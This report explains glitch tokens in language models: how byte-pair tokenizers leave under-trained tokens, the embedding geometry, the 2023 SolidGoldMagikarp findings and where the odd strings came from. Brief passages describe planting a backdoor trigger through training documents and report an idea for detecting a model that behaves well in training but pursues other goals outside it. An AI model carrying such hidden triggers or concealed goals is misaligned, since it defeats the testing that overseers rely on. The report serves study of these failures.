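# Glitch tokens and other rare inputs that make language models misbehave

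## How text becomes tokens and how models learn them

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model's output inconsistent with its input. The vocabulary is a fixed list of text pieces, called tokens, which the model uses instead of letters to predict how a text continues. A token may be a word, part of a word or a few bytes. Most tokens cause no trouble, but a glitch token in the input may make the model substitute an unrelated word, answer evasively or produce nonsense, even when the request is trivial.

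The best-known example dates from early 2023. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space). They used variants of "Please can you repeat back the string", followed by the string. ChatGPT answered "distribute", and reliably did so again when they regenerated the reply. Nothing suggests that anyone had set this response up.

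Researchers define "glitch token" in two ways. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) defines it by its cause, as a token that was nearly or entirely absent from the model's training. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a token that can make the output go wrong, whatever the reason. The two groups overlap but are not identical, so this report uses a separate term, "under-trained token", for one that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data.

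### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle other words. BPE gives frequent words their own entries in the vocabulary and builds rare words from shorter pieces.

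The procedure starts with single characters as its units. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever it occurs, and adds that unit to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps for a chosen number of rounds, which is the only setting.

Sennrich and colleagues printed a short program that runs on a toy corpus: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. With "·" for the marker that closes each word, the vocabulary starts at eleven entries, ten letters and the marker. The pair e–s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs tie with it, and the program takes the one it counted first. Ten rounds give this:

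| Round | Pair joined | Count | New entry | Uses left after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 0 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 0 |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· | 3 |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | 0 |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | 2 |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne | 0 |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new | 0 |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· | 6 |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· | 5 |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi | 3 |

The corpus has shrunk from 95 units to 28, as intended, but half of the new vocabulary entries no longer occur in it. For example, "es" came from the most frequent pair in the corpus, but the next round merged every instance of it into "est". BPE does not delete entries, so "es" stays in the vocabulary. A leftover entry like this, whose text almost always appears inside a longer token, is called a fragment token.

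A fragment can still turn up later. For example, this tokenizer splits the word "new", which never appears on its own in the corpus, into the entry "new" followed by "·". A model trained only on these four words would then receive a token that was absent from its training data, even though "new" is an ordinary English word.

Sennrich and colleagues anticipated the problem. A footnote in their paper mentions "safeguar", a piece that had been merged into "safeguard" everywhere it occurred in their training text. They found no such pieces in their test data, but proposed undoing merges until only known pieces remained. They also left infrequent pieces out of their network's vocabulary. The language models that Land and Bartolo examined years later keep the component pieces after each merge, including such fragments.

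OpenAI's GPT-2 set the pattern for those models. Its tokenizer, described by Radford, Wu and colleagues in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, can encode any string because its merges start from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. The final vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The tokenizer blocks merges between different kinds of character, such as letters and punctuation, but makes an exception for spaces, so many entries begin with one. The vocabulary also contains fragments that were merged into longer entries. For example, Rumbelow and Watkins list " TheNitrome" as entry 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" as entry 42,090, and both caused misbehavior.

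How much of a modern vocabulary consists of such leftovers? Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, computed for each token the ratio

$$R = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2}$$

where $F_1$ counts the token's appearances on its own in a tokenized corpus and $F_2$ counts the appearances of all longer tokens that contain it in their merge history. In the toy corpus "est·" scores 3/9 and "est" scores 0/9. A low ratio alone would also catch useful pieces, such as the prefix "re", so Sun and colleagues kept only tokens with predictable neighbours. " includ", for instance, precedes little besides "e", "es", "ed" and "ing". By this measure fragments make up between 4% (BLOOM) and 10% (Google's Gemma 3) of the English entries in six widely used tokenizers. In the one that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, they number 10,337 out of 128,856. The frequencies come from a public web corpus, not from each model's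 own training data, and the cut-offs differ between types of tokenizer. The ranking of the six therefore means little, though the rough size of the share is probably sound.

### Input and output embeddings

A network computes with numbers, so each token needs some. Its input embedding is the list of numbers that stands for the token when the model reads it. In the smallest GPT-2 that list is 768 numbers long. The layers of the network turn the input embeddings of the text so far into a single vector $h$. A second list for each token, its output embedding, then serves to score that token as a possible continuation. With $v_k$ for the output embedding of token $k$, the model's probability that $k$ comes next is

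$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(v_k \cdot h)}{\sum_x \exp(v_x \cdot h)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token whose output embedding points the same way as $h$ gets a high score.

All these numbers start out random or nearly so. During training, the model processes text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to give the token that actually follows a higher probability. GPT-2's training text was WebText, about eight million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

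Training doesn't separately teach a model what a token means or how it is spelled. A person seeing "SolidGoldMagikarp" for the first time can recognize "solid" and "gold", but GPT-2 receives only the token's number, 43,453, and not its letters. Anything the model has learned about the token must come from training text that contained it or that discussed its spelling in other tokens.

Training changes the two embeddings of a rare token very differently. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) derived the updates for a network that reads one word at a time. A word's input embedding changes only when the network reads that word, but every output embedding changes at every step. The correct word's output embedding moves towards $h$, and each of the others moves away from $h$ in proportion to the probability the network gave that word. So if a token never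 occurs in the training text, its output embedding is repeatedly pushed away from $h$, while its input embedding stays at its random starting point unless the training procedure also shrinks unused weights.

That holds for models with two separate tables, or untied embeddings. Press and Wolf recommended tying them, or using one table for both jobs. Tying improved their models' predictions and saved memory. The saving is large in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) puts the embedding tables at 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, an open research model. GPT-2 has tied embeddings. Among newer models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as tied and DeepSeek-V3 as untied. Alibaba's Qwen3 family uses tied embeddings in models of up to 4 billion parameters and untied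 embeddings in models of 8 billion or more.

With tied embeddings, training adjusts a token's vector at every step even if the token never appears in the training text, but only as a wrong answer. Lopardo and colleagues found that, across whole vocabularies, tied embeddings also resemble output embeddings more than input embeddings. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After a linear alignment, the tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output table and 0.53 with the untied input table. (The two versions were also trained on different releases of the same dataset, so tying is not the only difference between them.) When a user types a token that a tied model never saw as input during training, the network receives a vector that training adjusted only for scoring outputs.

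### Why a vocabulary can contain tokens the model hardly sees

Developers build and freeze the tokenizer before they train the model. Land and Bartolo point out that the tokenizer is usually built from a smaller dataset, which ideally represents the model's training data but often does not. A string that appears often in the tokenizer's data is added to the vocabulary as a token. If the string is missing from the model's training data, the token stays in the vocabulary, but the model has almost nothing to learn it from.

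Several developers have reused a vocabulary with different training data, which allows a rough test of the explanation. For each model, Land and Bartolo took the roughly 1,000 tokens that looked most under-trained and prompted the model to repeat them. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same text collection, had 10 confirmed tokens. OLMo 7B, which uses nearly the same tokenizer but was trained on other data, had 178. The largest GPT-2 had 67, while GPT-J, an independent model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, had 200. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

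These models differ in more than their data, so the comparison is only suggestive. Size does not seem to drive the result, since Pythia 6.7B, which is a third as large as GPT-NeoX but has the same tokenizer and training text, had 14. Training the tokenizer and the model on the same text does not bring the count to zero, because merging still leaves fragments in the vocabulary. One of these, "FFIRMED", is the token that most consistently causes problems in GPT-NeoX.

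### Rare strings, rare tokens and rare arrangements

A string can be rare even if every token in it is common. The tokenizer cuts an unfamiliar surname into familiar pieces, just as the toy tokenizer cuts "lower" into "low", "e", "r" and "·". Tokenizers use BPE to handle such strings, and it usually handles them well.

Text that looks harmless, on the other hand, may contain a rare token. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model described "fort awesome", which consists of normal tokens, as an icon library, but described "fortawesome", a single glitch token, as a game about building forts. Typing errors can also produce rare tokens. Sun and colleagues show that "asssembly", with an extra "s", splits into "ass" and "sembly", and models seldom encounter "sembly".

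Common tokens can also appear in rare arrangements, because the same text can usually be divided into tokens in many ways. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Tokens?* that " cat" could be one token, or a space and "cat", or " c" and "at". A BPE tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, so it always divides a given text the same way. This division is called the canonical tokenization. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that a token sequence is canonical if converting it to text and tokenizing that text again gives the same sequence. In GPT-2, the sequence "th", "e" is not canonical, because the tokenizer turns that text into the single token "the". Canonical tokenizations can look odd, as when GPT-2 divides "Thing" into "T" and "hing" rather than "Th" and "ing".

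A noncanonical sequence cannot occur in ordinary training data, however large the dataset, because the tokenizer never produces it, but software can still feed one to a model directly. Milder cases are canonical sequences containing adjacent tokens that rarely appear together in real text. Every new sentence is also a new arrangement of tokens, and models routinely handle those. They often handle much stranger input too. Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions split into tokens in random noncanonical ways, and it kept 93% of its normal performance on average across 20 benchmarks. OLMo 2 7B kept 73%. Rarity alone therefore does not establish that a model will misbehave, since a model can answer sensibly even when the input was entirely absent from training.

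### Planted and unplanted conditionals

A rare-input conditional is behaviour that appears only on inputs that seldom or never occur in ordinary use or testing. A planted backdoor is a rare-input conditional that someone deliberately put into the model, for example by adding training documents in which a chosen phrase always precedes a chosen output. ChatGPT's "distribute" response looks similar from the outside, because a particular string produces that word and the model otherwise behaves normally. The difference is that a person chose the backdoor's trigger and usually its response.

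Ordinary testing is unlikely to find either kind. If a token occurs once in a billion tokens of normal text, a test set of ten million tokens has about a 1% chance of containing it. Someone testing ChatGPT on such text in early 2023 could have checked thousands of times that it repeats a short string when asked, without ever finding the strings it failed to repeat.

The Magikarp exchange shows that a description of the model fitted on normal text misses something. It is harder to say whether training produced the missing conditionals. Training may have attached a particular response to a particular rare input. Or it may have left the input's embedding close to random, in which case the response is just what the rest of the network outputs for a vector it was never trained to process. The model's consistency in answering "distribute" doesn't settle the question, because a fixed network that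 receives the same meaningless vector in the same sentence will tend to give the same answer each time. It would help to know whether a strange response contains content that the model could only have learned from text about that string, and whether the response persists once the model has been trained properly on the token.

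## The first glitch tokens: GPT-2 and GPT-3 in early 2023

In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment research, building a tool that finds inputs leading a language model to a chosen output. They came across the glitch tokens while investigating why the tool worked, and described both the tool and the tokens in a post on 5 February.

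### Searching for prompts

They called their method prompt generation. The user picks a target token, such as " girl", and the program looks for the input that makes the model most likely to produce that token next. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, in which a program starts from a random picture, calculates how to change each pixel to raise the score for "goldfish", makes a small change and repeats. The final picture shows what the classifier responds to. If it shows only water, the classifier has learned to detect the places where goldfish appear.

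Tokens are discrete, so a search can't change them gradually the way it can change a pixel's brightness. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore adjusted the input embeddings, which are vectors of numbers. Most vectors don't correspond to any token, so a user couldn't type them as input. Rumbelow and Watkins added constraints that kept the vectors close to those of real tokens during the search.

Such a search can only work if tokens with similar embeddings tend to have similar meanings. Rumbelow and Watkins found that this was the case when they ran k-means clustering on the embeddings of the GPT vocabulary. K-means starts with a chosen number of random centre points, assigns every embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. Many of the groups contained tokens with related meanings, and these groups reappeared when the procedure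 started from different random centres.

### The same strings near every centre

To see what a cluster was about, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to its centre. They expected a token related to the cluster's other members, but the same few odd tokens appeared in run after run. These were control characters and long strings such as " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Usually, the odd token did not belong to the cluster whose centre it was nearest to.

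Many of these tokens lie close to the centroid, the average of all the embeddings. The researchers first guessed, wrongly, that they lay closest to the origin, the point where every number is zero. The centroid can be a long way from the origin. In GPT-J, for example, *Mapping the semantic void* (2023) puts the distance between the two at 1.718. Most GPT-J tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid, and about 1,000 lie closer. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.063 from it.

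Some geometry shows why tokens in the middle would keep turning up. Measure everything from the centroid, and suppose that the $n$ members $x_i$ of a cluster all lie at distance 1. If their average $m$ lies at distance $c$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i - m \rVert^2 = 1 - c^2$$

A token at the centroid has a squared distance of $c^2$ from the cluster's centre $m$, so it is closer to $m$ than a typical member is whenever $c^2$ is less than one half. This holds for any loose cluster, because members that point in many directions largely cancel out when averaged. One central token can therefore be the nearest token to many cluster centres, although k-means assigns it to only one cluster. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that the odd tokens tended to collect in a few clusters of their own.

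Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) saw the same effect again the next day in a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*. The anomalous tokens kept appearing among the nearest neighbours of almost any token they looked up. A reader identified this as hubness, a known property of high-dimensional data in which a few points become neighbours of a great many others. The anomalous tokens' closeness to so many words is therefore not a sign of a hidden meaning.

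### Asking the models to repeat the strings

A web search for the strings found nothing substantial, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and " guiActiveUn" as " reception". With most of the odd tokens, it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

ChatGPT was hard to experiment on because OpenAI kept changing it. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", it first said "Followers", a couple of weeks later said "406", and after that stalled. Most of the later tests therefore used davinci-instruct-beta, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Users could also set its temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, a model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always get the same reply.

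The prompts were twelve variants of "Please can you repeat back the string", with changes in word order and quotation marks. GPT-3's failures took many forms:

| Kind of failure | Token in the prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Substitution of another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" |
| Evasion | several | "I can't hear you." |
| Appeal to security | several | "You are not authorized to access this information." |
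| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Spelling out something else | " strutConnector" | "C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L" |
| Religious theme | " Dragonbound" | "Deity" |
| Varying output at temperature zero | " guiActiveUn" | "You are not a robot." or "You are a banana." |

Some of these replies were consistent. All twelve prompts for " Dragonbound" produced "Deity". Others varied: the two replies for " guiActiveUn" came up about equally often, and " petertodd" produced a range of ominous replies.

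The catalogue contains the most striking of many thousands of replies, and a typical reply was probably duller. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of the replies contained " newcom", a token the models could repeat without trouble. "slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also recurred, but less often. A reader suggested that these fragments came from software that trims words to their stems. That would explain why they were in the vocabulary, but nobody could explain why GPT-3 produced them in answer to unrelated strings.

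The sinister tone of some replies also needs to be checked against prompts without glitch tokens. Another reader gave a GPT-3 model a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language, and asked for a sentence in which the language's inventor might describe itself. The model wrote about "a powerful being" that could distribute its own code across the universe. Watkins suggested a comparison, so the reader sent the same prompt without the tokens, and the model wrote about "a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential". The wording of the question was evidently enough to bring out the theme.

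### How many tokens were affected

Rumbelow and Watkins prompted davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. A program compared the replies with the originals, ignoring differences such as capitalization, and narrowed the vocabulary to a few thousand possible glitch tokens. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50, and it failed to repeat 374 of them.

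They judged about 133 of the 374 to be "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". Many in the confused group were pieces of familiar words, apparently fragments left over from byte-pair encoding. ChatGPT could produce these pieces inside a word but tended not to output them alone. Instead it completed them, turning "bsite" into "website" and "ignty" into "sovereignty". Unlike the reply "distribute", these completions are reasonable guesses at what the user meant.

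The 133 weird tokens make up about 0.3% of the vocabulary, but the count depends on the procedure, which excluded any token that ChatGPT could repeat in a list, even if GPT-3 had failed on it. Rumbelow and Watkins called their definition fuzzy and later extended the list to 141 tokens. " Leilan" and "aterasu" appear both on that list and among the 241 confused tokens.

An exchange in the comments shows that the token matters more than the text. A reader found that ChatGPT failed to repeat "rawdownload" inside quotation marks but managed it without them. Watkins explained that the tokenizer turns the word into the single token 30,905 when it directly follows a quotation mark. When the word follows a space, the tokenizer splits it into two common tokens, " raw" and "download". Watkins granted that the quotation marks may have changed the reply in other ways, but the explanation held up over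 many variants of the prompt.

Readers also tested what the models had learned about the strings. One asked text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model, for words associated with each token. For " SolidGoldMagikarp" it listed "Disperse", "Allocate", "Circulate" and similar verbs, so it treated the token as a word meaning "distribute" even when it wasn't asked to repeat it. For " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, it listed "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin", which it must have learned from text connecting the name with Bitcoin. The model had therefore learned about some of the weird tokens, but its associations for others, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", had nothing to do with the string.

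### GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-3 compared

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's embeddings, so Rumbelow and Watkins studied embedding geometry only in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which share its vocabulary. These models had not been trained to follow instructions and almost never repeated a glitch token on request. The researchers therefore showed them three examples of a string followed by an arrow and the same string, then gave a fourth string and let the model complete the pattern. They tested 85 glitch tokens, with 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits for comparison.

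| Model | Embeddings | Position of most glitch tokens | Glitch tokens repeated | Words repeated | Nonsense repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | tied | near the centroid | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2, largest | tied | far from the centroid | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | untied | near the centroid | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings are the most useful comparison. Most of them had presumably never appeared in GPT-J's training data, but it copied every one, because the tokenizer splits such strings into short pieces that are each common. It failed to copy four-fifths of the glitch tokens in the same format, so the strangeness of the text can't explain the failures.

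Nearness to the centroid was a good lead for finding glitch tokens, but it could not define them because the pattern had exceptions. In the largest GPT-2, the tokens nearest the centroid are ordinary ones such as " It" and " That", and the glitch tokens are among the farthest away. The farthest of all is "rawdownload", at a distance of 3.34 compared with an average of 1.84. In the smallest GPT-2, four of the twenty tokens farthest from the centroid, including "inventoryQuantity" and "natureconservancy", are on the list of 141 weird tokens.

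Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that the model whose glitch tokens lay far from the center was also the best at repeating them, and suggested that a central position might make a token harder to repeat. Three models are too few to tell, and they also differ in other ways. GPT-J was trained on different text than GPT-2, and Land and Bartolo later confirmed three times as many under-trained tokens in it as in the largest GPT-2. That alone could explain why GPT-J was worse at repeating glitch tokens despite being larger.

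The older models also produced blander replies than GPT-3. Their replies often included apologies, and " newcom" had no special role in them. The largest GPT-2 model sometimes produced repeated claims that it was "the most powerful in the world". However, models of that generation often got stuck in loops on ordinary prompts too, so the glitch tokens may not have caused the repetition.

### The first explanation and the objections

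Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a possible, partial explanation, which was that the tokenizer's data differed from the models' training data. Land and Bartolo later examined the same mismatch. Many of the strange strings looked like leftovers from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads, and OpenAI may have left such material out of the more carefully chosen text it used to train the models.

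This explains the failures to repeat tokens better than it explains the geometry. Rumbelow and Watkins admitted that they had no good argument for why unused tokens should lie near the centroid. In the follow-up, they suggested that the embeddings had stayed close to their random starting values, and that different starting values might explain the differences between models. The GPT-J figures don't fit the simplest version of that idea, because random vectors scattered around the origin would have an average near the origin, while GPT-J's unused tokens cluster about 1.7 from it. Either something moved them as a group or the starting values were not centred on the origin.

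They attributed the varying output at temperature zero to rounding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two runs of the same calculation can differ slightly. These differences don't matter when one token is much more likely than the others, but they can decide the outcome when two are almost equally likely, and a different first token may lead to a different sentence. A near tie would produce two replies about equally often, as happened with " guiActiveUn". The explanation fits " SolidGoldMagikarp" less well, since some later GPT-3 models gave one particular reply a probability of over 99%.

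Some readers objected that GPT-3's geometry could not be reliably inferred from GPT-2's. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so an unused token's position reflects only its training as a wrong answer. In an untied model, the token's input vector should stay near its starting value. A reader of the second post pointed out that GPT-J is untied and expected this to hurt the model's ability to repeat rare tokens.

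Whether a model is tied matters, but it does not explain the differences among the three models. The two GPT-2 models are both tied and show opposite patterns, while untied GPT-J resembles the smaller of them. A possible explanation is that a token's score $v_k \cdot h$ can stay low in a tied model in more than one way. The vector $v_k$ can sit in the middle of the cloud of embeddings, where some other token always scores higher, or far out in a direction that $h$ seldom takes. The smallest GPT-2 mostly fits the first arrangement and the largest the second, although nobody had followed the embeddings through training to check.

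*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) turned the idea of a central position into a proof. Suppose a token's output embedding $v_0$ is a weighted average of other tokens' output embeddings, with positive weights $a_i$ that add up to 1. Then for any $h$

$$v_0 \cdot h = \sum_i a_i \,(v_i \cdot h) \le \max_i \,(v_i \cdot h)$$

so some other token always scores at least as high. Except in the case of an exact tie, a model at temperature zero can never produce the token, whatever its other layers compute.

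Checking directly which tokens lie inside the cloud was too slow, so the post tested GPT-J's embeddings against three million random directions and recorded which token scored highest each time. There were 510 tokens that never scored highest, including 85 of the 133 weird ones. When random vectors replaced the trained embeddings, every token scored highest at least 16 times.

The weird tokens clearly occupy an unusual place, but the test doesn't show that GPT-J can't produce them. Most of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary are letters, digits and punctuation marks, and 72 of the 93 never won either, though GPT-J writes them all the time. The proof also requires output embeddings, and the post wrongly assumed that GPT-J uses a single table for input and output.

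For GPT-2 that assumption is correct. *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens in GPT2* (2023) distinguished tokens that are hard to produce from those that are impossible to produce. A token is hard to produce if another one scores higher even when $h$ points exactly along the token's own embedding. It is impossible to produce if no $h$ gives it the top score. The smallest GPT-2 has both kinds, and many of them were familiar, such as " TheNitrome" and "InstoreAndOnline". According to a warning later added at the top of the post, the code had a bug, and probably more tokens are hard to produce, and fewer impossible, than the text suggests.

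None of this explains why ChatGPT read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". A model that can't produce a token may still read it correctly, and could then describe the string or spell it in smaller pieces. ChatGPT's failure began earlier, when it read the token.

### Telling models apart by their mistakes

By February 2023 OpenAI offered several instruction-following versions of GPT-3 without always saying which base model each came from. A few days after the first post, janus and Pressman (2023), in *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, found a clue in the models' mistakes. They reasoned that if a glitch token's apparent meaning depends on where its random starting vector fell, models with the same starting point should make the same mistakes.

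The pseudonymous janus asked each model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", sometimes supplying the first words of the reply. For each comparison, janus picked a next token to which the instruction-following model gave a high probability, and checked what probabilities the five base models gave it.

| Next token | Instruction-following model | Best-matching base model | Highest among the other base models |
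|---|---|---|---|
| "dis" | text-davinci-002: 99.99% | code-davinci-002: 32.04% | 0.04% |
| "dist" | text-davinci-003: 99.84% | code-davinci-002: 32.74% | 0.06% |
| "Go" | text-curie-001: 11.91% | curie: 2.79% | 0.007% |
| "An" | text-babbage-001: 65.17% | babbage: 0.46% | 0.19% |
| "Re" | text-ada-001: 24.43% | ada: 0.30% | 0.20% |

"dis" begins "disperse" and "dist" begins "distribute". The base model code-davinci-002 produced both words, and each of its descendants settled on one. ChatGPT, which comes from the same base model, also settled on "distribute". This family was already publicly known, so it served as a test of the method, which the method passed. The match for curie is also clear, but the matches for babbage and ada rest on small differences between small probabilities. For text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta, no base model was a clear match.

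The post reports similar results for other glitch tokens but gives figures only for " SolidGoldMagikarp". A commenter urged caution about judging such methods from the outside without measuring how often they give a false match or miss a true one.

The results don't establish that the random starting vectors are responsible. An instruction-following model begins as a copy of its base model, so it also inherits whatever the base model learned in training. To separate the effect of the starting vectors from the effect of training, someone would have to train two models independently from the same starting values.

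Before instruction training, the model split about two-thirds of its probability almost evenly between two words. Afterwards, it gave nearly all its probability to one word. janus noted that text-davinci-002 generally strongly favors its top choice, so the unvarying reply "distribute" does not necessarily reflect a strong association with the token. Later training may have strengthened a weak preference, along with all the model's others.

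Pressman thought that if unfamiliar inputs expose differences that normal inputs hide, developers might use them early in training to detect a model that will behave well in training but pursue some other goal outside it. They could then stop the run. Commenters found the idea promising, but one pointed out that the experiment had distinguished base models by what may be meaningless accidents of their starting values, and that a detector for dangerous goals would have to ignore such differences.

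### The change of 14 February

On 14 February Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their first post saying that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. A reader had found that it now repeated and understood every string, and Watkins replied that OpenAI seemed to have made the change overnight. They could see only the model's replies, so they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had retrained the model, changed how it split text into tokens, or dealt with the known strings separately.

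The change did not affect the GPT-3 models in the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out its models directly. Those models, davinci-instruct-beta in particular, were as glitchy as before, and Watkins kept experimenting with them.

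## Where the strange strings came from, and which cases that leaves unexplained

In mid-February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins searched the web for the origins of the glitch tokens. Byte-pair encoding only adds pieces that are frequent in its sample of text, so each of these strings must once have been common somewhere. Their search did not address why the tokens made models fail.

### Usernames, shop pages and game logs

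SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, Smartstocks, Adinida and davidjl123 are Reddit users who posted very often in r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards together. Reddit shows the author's name with every post, so the most active members' names recur constantly. The name davidjl123 entered the vocabulary as " davidjl", without the digits, because GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't merge letters with numbers.

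Other strings came from the back end of an online shop. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShipAvailable" and "inventoryQuantity" appear in the source code of a page that seems to describe an ivory dress. "DeliveryDate" probably comes from "soDeliveryDate", which Rumbelow and Watkins found on a broken page of another site.

Many more came from video games. Ten of the tokens come from Kerbal Space Program, including "srfN" and "sqor", which appear in a saved game that someone uploaded to demonstrate a bug. "ForgeModLoader" appears in Minecraft logs. " Leilan", " Dragonbound" and " Mechdragon" come from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. Three tokens for pieces of "サーティワン" ("thirty-one"), each contained in the next, apparently come from the same game. The ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, known for its 31 flavours, once sponsored a dungeon in it, and seven of the names in that dungeon began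 with "サーティワン".

A web search can turn up a possible source for a string, but can't confirm it. For instance, "largeDownload" appears all over academic websites, apparently because a script runs "View large" and "Download slide" together, but it could also have come from elsewhere. The evidence for Puzzle & Dragons as a source is better. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) reports that a reader found garbled dumps of the game's data in the publicly accessible fifth of the text used to build the vocabulary.

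Token numbers also give clues to where a string came from. GPT-2 numbers its tokens in the order byte-pair encoding created them, from frequent pairs to rarer ones, so tokens with neighbouring numbers were about equally frequent. Rumbelow and Watkins could not find "assetsadobe" anywhere online, and they attributed "natureconservancy" to a Canadian charity's web address. In *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, the pseudonymous writer Lao Mein (2024) noticed that the two have the numbers 41,382 and 41,380, and concluded that both came from copies of nature.org. That would make sense if the same page template printed both strings, but unrelated strings can also be equally frequent by chance. Lao Mein traced nearly all the known glitch tokens but found no source for "?????-" or "?????-?????-".

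### Did someone filter the material out?

These origins fit Rumbelow and Watkins's first explanation, that OpenAI built the tokenizer on material that it later left out of the model's training text. OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to remove at least the counting threads, since a model learns little about language from consecutive numbers.

Land and Bartolo's comparison of models with a shared vocabulary supports the general idea of a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's, but the evidence of deliberate filtering is much weaker. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper describes one dataset and does not mention a separate one for the tokenizer.

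A reader made this point in a discussion of " gmaxwell" and " petertodd", the usernames of two Bitcoin developers. The developer behind " gmaxwell" had suggested that bots posted large amounts of harassment about both men on Reddit, and that someone later removed it from Reddit or from the training data. The reader answered that ChatGPT could describe both men when given their full names, and that many other websites mention the usernames. The reader found it more plausible that Reddit had deleted the posts before OpenAI compiled its list of links, but saw little evidence for that either.

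The mismatch in GPT-3 can be explained without a filter. GPT-3 inherited GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on a different and much larger collection of text, where a string common in GPT-2's data could be rare. This fits Land and Bartolo's finding that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The change in training data does not explain GPT-2's own glitch tokens.

Lao Mein thinks that most glitch tokens were not excluded from GPT-2's training data. Given "TheNitromeFan" and a blank line, GPT-2 once wrote about the history of "this subreddit", as if continuing a Reddit post. Its training data therefore probably included the name on Reddit, or at least close to text about Reddit. But Lao Mein never got GPT-2 to count, although a model trained on many counting threads might be expected to. Lao Mein attributes this to the tokenizer, which gives many three-digit numbers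 their own tokens, with no regular order to help the model learn the sequence, but the absence of counting threads from the training data would explain the failure equally well.

At least one odd token appears often in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The token is "ÃÂ" repeated to a length of 64, a typical result of decoding text wrongly. Lao Mein found 9,468 instances of it, all from archive.org. Rumbelow and Watkins had found that GPT-3 could not repeat any of the shorter strings of this kind. OpenWebText is not GPT-3's training data, but the case suggests that a token can appear thousands of times in training without the model learning much about how to use it.

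### " davidjl" in GPT-4

OpenAI built a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4. Watkins later thought ChatGPT's sudden recovery in February 2023 was probably just the result of a switch to this vocabulary. The model would then receive " petertodd", for example, as " pet", "erto" and "dd", which appeared in many other words in its training data.

The new vocabulary still had an entry for " davidjl". In June 2023, Willison reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". He suggested that the string referred to davidjl123, who led the r/counting table with 163,477 posts. Readers found that GPT-4 still failed on the token in January 2024, almost a year after Rumbelow and Watkins published their list.

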